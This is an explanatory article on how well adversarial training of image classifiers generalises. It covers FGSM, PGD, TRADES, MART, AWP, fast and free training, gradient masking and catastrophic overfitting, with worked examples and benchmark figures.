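# How far adversarial training generalises to new attacks and datasets

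## What adversarial training is and what generalisation means here

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the model fail, so that the model resists such alterations later. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier scores each possible class for an image and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to lower a loss. The loss is a number that is small when the correct class gets a high score and large when it does not.

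An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, although the right answer has not changed. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple reason why small changes are enough. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight of average size m and adds up the products. Shifting every value by ε in the harmful direction then moves the total by ε × m × n. An image has thousands of values, so the total can change a lot even when ε is small. Neural networks are not linear like this model, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same attack to work.

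Bai, Luo and colleagues, in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, trace the idea of training against an opponent to game-theoretic work from 2004 and 2005. They credit Szegedy and colleagues (2014) with first training neural networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues then reduced the computation this required. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial training lowered the error rate on their adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they made the test examples with the same one-step attack that they had used in training, so this result doesn't show how the network would do against any other attack.

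### Norms, budgets and perturbation sets

A perturbation set contains all the altered versions of an input that an attacker is allowed to use. Researchers usually define it with a norm, which measures the size of a change. For example, if an attacker brightens one pixel of a two-pixel image by 3 levels and darkens the other by 4, the L1 norm of the change is 7, the sum of the absolute changes. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The L∞ norm is 4, the largest change to either pixel. The budget, written ε, is the largest size allowed in the chosen norm.

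The most common budget in the literature is 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value independently by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the full range. The result must still be a valid image, so the definition in *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires every value to stay between 0 and 1.

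*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust models. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, it adopted budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it adopted 4/255 in L∞. It used budgets small enough that an image's true label should stay the same. The two CIFAR-10 budgets permit different sets of changes, and neither set contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 change of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by half its range, which exceeds the L∞ budget.

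The perturbation set is one part of the threat model, the assumptions about an attacker. The other parts are what the attacker wants to achieve and how much they know about the model. Croce and colleagues assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the model completely.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work has kept. Up to notation, it is

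$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, S(x) the perturbation set around the image, θ the model's weights and L the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the altered image in S(x) that gives the highest loss, with the weights held fixed. The expectation E averages that highest loss over images drawn from the data distribution D. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that make this average as low as possible. In practice the trainer has only a finite set of images and alternates between attacking the current model and updating the weights on the resulting images. Later methods such as TRADES change the loss but keep the inner search.

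The inner maximisation matters because adding random noise of size ε to the training images, which takes far less computation than searching for the worst perturbation, gives little protection. In a control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network trained with a random +ε or −ε on every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, hardly better than a network with no defence. Noise helps so little because random shifts mostly cancel out, while an attacker chooses shifts that all push the network's output in the same direction.

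If training could drive the objective close to zero, almost no image from D would have an adversarial example in its perturbation set. That guarantee would hold only for S and D. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so both training and testing depend on an attack, an algorithm that searches the perturbation set and may miss adversarial examples in it.

### FGSM and PGD on two pixels

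The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient for each pixel and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

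In an invented example, an image has two pixels with values 150 and 100, and the attack can change each by at most 8 levels (an L∞ budget of 8). The classifier is correct when its score, 20 − 3a − b, is above zero, where a and b are the changes to the two pixels. Raising either pixel lowers the score and so increases the loss, so FGSM raises both by 8, to 158 and 108. The score drops to 20 − 24 − 8 = −12, and the classifier errs. When the score is linear, as it is here, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget.

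If the two pixels interact, the score could instead be 20 − 3a − b + ab/2. The slopes at the starting image are the same as before, so FGSM again moves the pixels to 158 and 108. The score is then 20 − 24 − 8 + 32 = 20, unchanged from the start. The attack fails because the slopes at the starting image are a poor guide to the score 8 levels away.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

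$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The number α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point of the perturbation set whenever a step has left it. For an L∞ budget the projection just clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. With α = 4, PGD does this to the second classifier:

| Step | Direction of the step | Pixels before clipping | Pixels after clipping | Score |
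|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | 150, 100 | 20 |
| 1 | up, up | 154, 104 | 154, 104 | 12 |
| 2 | up, down | 158, 100 | 158, 100 | −4 |
| 3 | up, down | 162, 96 | 158, 96 | −16 |
| 4 | up, down | 162, 92 | 158, 92 | −28 |

After one step, the slope for the second pixel has changed sign, so PGD moves that pixel back the other way. It finds an adversarial example at step 2 and the worst point in the perturbation set at step 4. On a real network, PGD is not guaranteed to reach the worst point, so attackers often run it several times from random starting positions. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model using PGD with a random start, 7 steps of 2 levels each, and a budget of 8 levels.

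The sign in both formulas comes from the L∞ norm. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) derive the step for any norm as the move of a given size that most increases a linear approximation of the loss. Under L2, this step follows the gradient itself, so pixels with steeper slopes change more. Under L1, it is enough to change only the pixel with the steepest slope. The norm therefore affects whether an attack changes the whole image faintly or a few places strongly.

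### Robust accuracy and union accuracy

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. Computing this share is impractical for large networks, so researchers usually use the term for the share still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget. The reported figure is an upper bound on the ideal one. Every adversarial example an attack finds is a real failure, but an image counted as correct may have an adversarial example that the attack missed, as happened with FGSM on the second two-pixel classifier.

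The RobustBench leaderboard tests CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. It lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% robust accuracy. A model from Mądry and colleagues' paper has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. The top-ranked entry, a 2024 model trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, has 93.68% and 73.71%.

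When an attacker can choose among several attacks, the relevant measure is union accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly under every listed attack. It cannot exceed accuracy under the most damaging attack, and it can be much lower if different attacks succeed on different images. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model against L∞ attacks alone and measured accuracy of 50.7% under L∞ attacks, 57.3% under L2 and 16.0% under L1. Its union accuracy was 15.6%, so the 41% average of the three figures would greatly overstate its robustness to an attacker who can choose among the three attack types.

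Papers define "union" accuracy differently. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) reports accuracy against the union of all attacks and average accuracy across perturbation types in separate columns. *Generalist++* (2025) instead defines "Union" as the average of L∞ and L2 robust accuracy. This average is always at least as high as true union accuracy over the same attacks, so figures under the two definitions are not comparable.

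### Prior and posterior

Some methods use many candidate models instead of one, and describing them requires two terms from Bayesian statistics. A prior is a probability distribution over unknown quantities, such as a network's weights or the clean image behind a corrupted one, before anyone has looked at the data. The posterior is the distribution after taking the data into account. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data given those quantities. Suppose there are only two possible settings of the weights, A and B, equally likely beforehand, and that A gives the observed training labels a probability of 0.08 while B gives them 0.02. The posterior is then 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A Bayesian classifier averages the predictions of A and B in those proportions, whereas ordinary training would return only A. A real network has millions of weights,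 so researchers can only approximate its posterior.

### Five questions behind the word "generalises"

A finding that adversarial training generalises, or fails to, may concern any of at least five questions. Bai and colleagues divide the subject into accuracy on clean images, robustness on test images and robustness to unseen attacks. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering 706 models, separates dataset shift, a change in the images, from threat shift, a change in the attacker's threat model. A finer division is needed to avoid confusing results about different kinds of generalisation.

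One kind of generalisation is robustness to a stronger attack on the same perturbation set. The model, the images and the budget stay the same, and only the search for adversarial examples improves. Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 model under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. These falling figures are increasingly accurate estimates of the same model's robustness. Training can also produce a model that resists only a weak attack. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no robustness to PGD.

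One kind of generalisation is whether robustness holds under a different perturbation set. The attacker might switch norms, recolour the image, distort its shapes or use a larger budget. A larger budget alone can greatly reduce accuracy. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 1/255. Its accuracy under PGD was 86.80% at that budget and 20.50% at 8/255.

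Generalisation in the textbook sense is from training images to new test images from the same source, with the attack unchanged. The gap between training and test performance is often modest for clean accuracy, but Bai and colleagues describe it as large for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a dataset of house numbers.

Generalisation can mean that the same training procedure still works when someone uses it to train a new model on another dataset, with no weights carried over. With one architecture and a perturbation budget of 8/255, Hou and Liu got 43.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 20.10% on CIFAR-100 (which has similar pictures but a hundred classes) and 36.76% on Tiny-ImageNet. These differences partly reflect the difficulty of each task, since clean accuracy also fell, from 84.07% on CIFAR-10 to 55.62% on CIFAR-100 and 51.50% on Tiny-ImageNet. The Tiny-ImageNet model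 kept the largest share of its clean accuracy under attack.

Generalisation also covers whether a trained model stays robust when its weights are reused on shifted images or a new task. Shifted images might come from a new collection or contain fog or blur, while a new task might involve classes the model never saw in training. Li and colleagues tested shifted images with the classes unchanged. One leading CIFAR-10 model fell from 70.7% robust accuracy on ordinary test images to 44.4% on average across the shifts. Part of that drop occurred because unfamiliar images are harder to classify even without an attack, as the model's clean accuracy also fell from 93.2% to 76.0%.

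Good results on one of these questions do not imply good results on another. The same leading model averaged 35.8% under six attacks not used in its training. An older model in the benchmark, trained with hypersphere embedding, scored 46.2% under those attacks, although it was much weaker in the setting it was trained for (53.8%) and weaker on shifted images (32.4%).

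## How the main training algorithms work

The algorithms below all alternate between attacking the current model and updating its weights. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a general procedure in which the attack and the weight update can use different losses. Most of the algorithms differ in those two losses or in where the attack starts.

The algorithms also differ in how much compute they need, which is easiest to measure in passes. One pass runs a batch forward and then backward through the network to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, the pixels, or both. Ordinary training takes one pass per weight update.

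### FGSM training

Szegedy and colleagues had found adversarial examples with a general-purpose optimiser, which was too slow to run inside a training loop. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single FGSM step. For each batch, their algorithm makes an FGSM example x′ from each clean image x and updates the weights to lower the average of the clean and the attacked loss:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta,x',y)$$

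The pass over the clean images gives both the pixel gradient and the clean half of the weight gradient, so one update takes two passes.

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes labelled y = ±1, FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation exactly. The attacked loss is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))), where w and b are the model's weights and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in w. The attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from y(w·x + b), the margin by which the model classifies an image correctly.

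### PGD training

Mądry and colleagues attributed the failure of FGSM training at large budgets to FGSM's narrow set of adversarial examples, which a network can fit without learning to resist PGD. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that the two attacks find similar examples. They instead trained with PGD, which searches the perturbation set more thoroughly. For each batch, PGD training picks a random starting point in each image's perturbation set, takes K PGD steps, and updates the weights to lower L(θ, xᴷ, y), the loss at the last point reached. The loss doesn't include clean images. Each update takes K + 1 passes, or eight for the 7-step version.

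The update uses the gradient at one attacked image, whereas the objective is a maximum over the whole perturbation set, so it isn't obvious that the update lowers the objective. Under Danskin's theorem, a descent step using the gradient at the maximising point does lower the maximum, but the theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximiser, and neural networks provide neither. Mądry and colleagues therefore tested the method experimentally and found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but at very similar losses, which suggests that one run per image is enough for training. A gradient attack could still miss an isolated point with a much higher loss.

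PGD training also needs a larger network than ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues used it on their smallest networks, the networks predicted one class for every image, although the same networks could learn to classify accurately from clean images.

### TRADES

PGD training gives the trainer no direct control over clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts. One is the ordinary error on clean images. The other, the boundary error, is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that have an adversarial example within the budget. Their algorithm, TRADES, has one term for each:

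$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'\in S(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

Here f(x) is the model's list of class probabilities, and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the attack has shifted the probabilities. With two classes, if the correct class has probability p on the clean image and q on the attacked one, the KL divergence is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much this shift counts towards the total loss.

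The inner search increases the KL term without using the label. The KL term and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the algorithm adds a tiny amount of random noise before taking K PGD steps. The weight update needs both the clean and the attacked images, which brings the total to about K + 2 passes.

In an invented example, a trainer must choose between two models based on two images. Model A is confident on clean images but easy to attack, while model B is less confident but its predictions change less under attack.

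| Model and image | Probability of correct class, clean | Same, attacked | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, both images | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.051 | 0.698 |
| B, image 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.357 | 0.022 |
| B, image 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.799 | 0.005 |

A two-class classifier is right when it gives the correct class a probability above 0.5. Model A therefore has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and model B has 50% of each. Averaged over the images, the TRADES loss is 0.051 + 0.698β for A and 0.578 + 0.013β for B. With β = 0.5 the losses are 0.40 and 0.58, so training would favour A. With β = 6 they are 4.24 and 0.66, so it would strongly favour B. The two losses are equal at β ≈ 0.77.

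Real networks change more gradually. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with a range of values for the weight β. Raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.53% to 50.64%. At β = 1, accuracy under attack was already 44.68% and clean accuracy was still 87.01%, so most of the gain in robustness came with less than half of the loss in clean accuracy.

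### MART

Image 2 in the example points to a weakness in TRADES. Model B gets the clean image wrong, but its prediction barely moves under attack, so the robustness term is close to zero. Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, started from a related point: an adversarial example is only well defined for an image that the model classifies correctly to begin with. Their algorithm, MART, treats misclassified images differently through the loss

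$$\mathrm{BCE}(f(x'),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)\,\big(1-f(x)_y\big)$$

where f(x)_y is the clean probability of the correct class. (This λ multiplies the second term, unlike the one in TRADES.) The factor 1 − f(x)_y is 0.05 for model A's images and 0.55 for model B's second image, so the KL term counts eleven times as much for the latter. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is the usual cross-entropy on the attacked image plus a penalty, −ln(1 − r), where r is the highest probability given to any wrong class. The search is ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy, and an update costs about as much as in TRADES.

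MART has no cross-entropy term for the clean image. With the numbers above, its loss is 1.83 + 0.035λ for A and 1.43 + 0.005λ for B, so B has the lower loss whatever the value of λ. λ therefore gives less control over clean accuracy than β does in TRADES.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

PGD, TRADES and MART all leave a large gap between training and test images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) gives the example of a small residual network that reached 84% robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images after 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and only 43% on test images. Networks with a wide gap also tended to have a sharp loss, meaning that a small shift in the weights raised the adversarial loss a lot. Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, therefore trains for a low loss at the worst nearby weights:

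$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x_i'\in S(x_i)}L(\theta+v,\,x_i',\,y_i)$$

The shift v_l in each layer l can be at most a fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights, typically 0.5%. For each batch, AWP

1. finds attacked images with PGD as usual,
2. takes one gradient step on v to raise the loss of the whole batch,
3. computes the weight gradient at the shifted weights θ + v, and
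4. applies that gradient and removes v again.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) uses one weight perturbation, v, for all the images, whereas an attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image. Computing v adds one pass, so training with ten PGD steps takes 12 passes instead of 11, which is consistent with the measured increase in training time of about 8%. AWP can be combined with PGD training, TRADES or MART because it doesn't change their loss functions.

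The direction of the shift matters a great deal. A random shift had to be about as large as the weights to flatten the loss as much as an adversarial one, and at that size the network trained badly. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that small adversarial shifts improve the best robust accuracy somewhat and large ones lower it. It attributed most of AWP's gain to suppressing robust overfitting, the decline in test robustness late in training. The original results are consistent with this. When that network was trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, AWP raised the best robust accuracy from 52.79% to 55.39%, but raised the accuracy at the end of training much more, from 44.44% to 54.73%.

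### Free and fast training

Each additional PGD step costs a pass. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, avoided the extra passes by using one backward computation for both gradients. Their "free" algorithm keeps a running perturbation δ and, for each batch,

1. runs one pass on x + δ to get the gradients for the weights and for the pixels,
2. updates the weights,
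3. moves δ by ε in the direction of the pixel gradient's sign and clips it to the budget, and
4. repeats this m times on the same batch, then carries δ over to the next batch.

Free training uses the same outer loss as PGD training. Each update takes one pass, and the trainer divides the number of epochs by m so that the total number of passes equals that of ordinary training. With m = 8, a CIFAR-10 network took 785 minutes to train, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for 7-step PGD training. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts was 46.33%, compared with 45.53% for the PGD-trained network, but its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used free training for all its adversarially trained models.

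Free training starts each batch with the perturbation computed for the previous one. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) saw little reason why that perturbation should suit a new batch, which contains different images. They suspected that free training worked because the search started somewhere other than the clean image. Their "fast" algorithm draws a random starting point within the budget, takes a single FGSM step of 1.25ε, clips the result and updates the weights on it, which takes two passes. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255. All the models were trained with the same general speed-ups, such as a special learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, and attacked using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

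| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Fast (random start, step 1.25ε) | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 |
| 7-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

In Wong and colleagues' own table, PGD training is 4.6 points more robust than fast training in the same setting, although they describe the two as equal. Fast training only matches the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported with a different network and a weaker attack. Much of the time saved also comes from the general speed-ups. PGD training took 69 minutes with them, compared with about 4,966 minutes for Mądry and colleagues' original training. Fast training is also fragile. Using a step of 2ε instead of 1.25ε reduced its accuracy under PGD to zero, a form of the collapse that one-step training is prone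 to.

On ImageNet the difference looks larger. *Generalist++* reports 26.24% accuracy under AutoAttack for a fast-trained ResNet-50 and 34.96% for a PGD-trained one, at a budget of 4/255. The two models may also have had different amounts of training, so the number of attack steps may not explain the whole difference.

### The algorithms under one evaluation

Papers that introduce an algorithm tend to compare it with older published numbers. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% accuracy for TRADES under 20-step PGD and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model, but the training settings differed, so the algorithm may not account for the whole gap. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* points out that TRADES and a later, much stronger implementation of PGD training differed in weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero), the starting noise for the attack and the handling of a normalisation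 layer. It also cites evidence that stopping PGD training early gives the same gains as almost all the proposed improvements, including TRADES.

A fairer comparison comes from the AWP experiments, which trained PGD, TRADES and MART on the same large network (WideResNet-34-10) and attacked each at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.07% | 56.10% | 52.60% |
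| PGD + AWP | 85.57% | 58.14% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 56.33% | 53.08% |
| TRADES + AWP | 85.36% | 59.27% | 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 51.10% |
| MART + AWP | 84.43% | 60.68% | 54.23% |

TRADES's lead over PGD training shrinks to half a point under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is 1.4 points lower. MART is the most robust of the three basic algorithms under the PGD attack but the least robust under AutoAttack. AWP improves all three by 1.4 to 3.1 points under AutoAttack. The robustness figures are all somewhat inflated, because the figure for each attack comes from the saved version of the model that did best against that attack on the test images.

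### Is the trade-off with clean accuracy inherent?

In most of these experiments, increasing robustness lowers clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which this trade-off is unavoidable. The input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker with budget ε can move any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error and a robust error of 50%, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

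This example proves that a conflict is possible, but it depends on a budget large enough to move an input from one class into another. When the attacker moves an input into the next stripe, the correct label changes, so the result is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. Suppose instead that any two inputs of different classes are more than 2ε apart. A classifier can then consistently give every point within ε of an input that input's label, and it makes no errors with or without an attack. For data like that, the trade-off has to come from too little data, too small a network, or the training method, rather than from the task itself.

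On MNIST, an easy task, raising β in TRADES from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. FGSM training even reduced the error on unattacked MNIST digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Training can fail when a network has too little capacity, as it did for the small networks that predicted only one class after PGD training.

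Extra data raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The AWP experiments included robust self-training, which uses an ordinary model to label additional unlabelled images and then applies the TRADES loss to them. It reached 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% under AutoAttack, about five and six points above plain TRADES, despite using a smaller network. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version that trains the robust model's prediction on an attacked unlabelled image to match the ordinary model's prediction on the clean one. Whenever the ordinary model is right, this penalises a wrong prediction even if it stays the same under attack, like model B's on image 2.

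The search for adversarial examples can also be too aggressive. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) proposed "friendly" adversarial training, which uses milder examples that the model gets wrong by only a little, and extended the method to TRADES and MART. In the *Generalist++* tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, friendly adversarial training had 3.4 points more clean accuracy than PGD training and 1.2 points less accuracy under AutoAttack. Many settings of β gain less clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy lost.

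The evidence suggests that most of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from data, capacity and training. The strongest model on the RobustBench leaderboard has 73.71% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is only about one point lower than the ordinarily trained network's. That would be impossible if the task itself forced a large loss of clean accuracy at 8/255. The task may still force a small loss, and anyone who increases β for a given network and dataset should still expect lower clean accuracy.

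### Separate learners for separate goals

*Generalist++*, from October 2025, attributes the trade-off partly to joint training, in which one set of weights has to serve both goals at every update with the same optimiser and learning rate. Its remedy borrows from meta-learning, a family of methods that train a model to be a good starting point for further learning. In the version aimed at clean and L∞ accuracy, two networks of identical design train side by side. One sees clean images and minimises ordinary cross-entropy. The other does 10-step PGD training. A third set of weights, the global learner, follows a running average of the two:

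$$\theta_g\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g+0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_{\text{adv}}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Here γ is a mixing ratio (unrelated to the γ in AWP) that changes on a schedule. The two networks train independently for the first 75 of 120 epochs. After that, the algorithm copies the global weights into both every five epochs. Copying after every epoch gave the networks too little time to specialise, which lowered clean accuracy, and copying every seven epochs was slightly worse than every five. One round of updates takes 12 passes, eleven for the PGD learner and one for the clean learner. Training requires three sets of weights in memory, but only the global set is needed afterwards.

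The most informative comparison is with a single network trained on the average of the clean and the PGD loss, since it pursues the same two goals jointly. All the figures are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.32% | 44.37% |
| Average of clean and PGD loss | 87.34% | 40.06% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 87.88% | 40.32% |
| *Generalist++*, clean and L∞ learners | 89.09% | 46.07% |

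The two-learner method scores higher on both measures, which is further evidence that the training procedure causes some of the trade-off. It is less clear that separating the goals causes the improvement, because the global learner is a running average of weights during training, which can improve clean and robust accuracy by itself. The comparison with TRADES is also limited, because β = 1 favours clean accuracy and the tests include neither a higher β nor AWP. The paper gives a bound on the global learner's error, but the proof assumes convex losses, which deep networks do not have.

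The advantage is much smaller on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 4/255, PGD training reached 64.02% clean accuracy and 34.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the two-learner method reached 65.48% and 35.88%.

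## Stronger attacks within the same perturbation set

Adversarial training computes its attacks from the gradients of the model it is training, so the weights affect both how well the model resists an attack and how good the attack is. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that one-step training can reach a low loss in two ways. The model may classify every point of the perturbation set correctly, or its loss may curve so sharply near each image that the one-step attack goes in a useless direction and misses the adversarial examples elsewhere in the set. The two-pixel classifier with the score 20 − 3a − b + ab/2 is a small example of the second. PGD finds its adversarial examples but FGSM misses them, so training on FGSM examples would have little to correct.

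### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients give an attack no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist. Tramèr and colleagues found it in an ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had earlier trained with one-step adversarial examples, using an L∞ budget of up to 16/256. The network's error rate was 22.0% on clean images and only 26.6% under the one-step attack used in training. It rose to 64.8% when the same attack began with a small random step away from the image, with the total change still within the budget. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step reached 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attack more than a step along the gradient at the original image.

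Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, generates some of the adversarial training examples using other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network being trained cannot influence. It lowered the worst error rate under attacks transferred from networks not used in training from 40.8% to about 34%. Networks trained this way were still vulnerable to white-box attacks that used several steps or a random start.

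Other defences mask gradients by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which this happens and a countermeasure for each:

- A defence may include a step with no usable derivative, such as some kinds of image denoising. The attacker runs the real step forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
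- A defence may be random, so that a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- A defence may run a long loop of computations, through which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid differentiating through the loop.

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of them completely and the seventh partially.

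They also listed five warning signs, any of which means that the attack is searching badly: one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, black-box attacks (which don't use the model's gradients) beat white-box ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger budget doesn't help the attacker, and an unlimited budget still leaves some images correctly classified. The absence of these signs is much weaker evidence that the attack is searching well. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that other researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some cases of obfuscation show none of the signs.

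### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can also set in suddenly during training. In one-step training, Wong and colleagues saw accuracy under PGD drop to zero within a couple of epochs, even on the training images, and called this collapse catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one such collapse in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

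Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its perturbation set. A value of 1 means that the gradient points the same way throughout the set, so FGSM finds the worst perturbation. A value near 0 means that the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the rest of the set. Within one epoch the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. In a tiny network with four filters, a single filter caused the low alignment. It had become an edge detector that amplified small noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find such filters in deep networks.

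Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches to examine the collapse more closely. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights kept its robustness throughout. When Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robustness fell by about three quarters. This explains why training doesn't recover, since almost nothing in the loss pushes the weights back. What starts the drift is less clear. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (April 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a planted trigger instead of the rest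 of the image.

A weak multi-step attack can fail to reveal the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% while accuracy under 10-step PGD collapsed.

### Remedies for the collapse

The remedy that takes the least compute is to stop training early. Wong and colleagues checked PGD accuracy on a single training batch and stopped when it dropped. With plain FGSM training, this gave 38.86% robust accuracy but only 71.14% clean accuracy, compared with 85.18% clean accuracy after full training.
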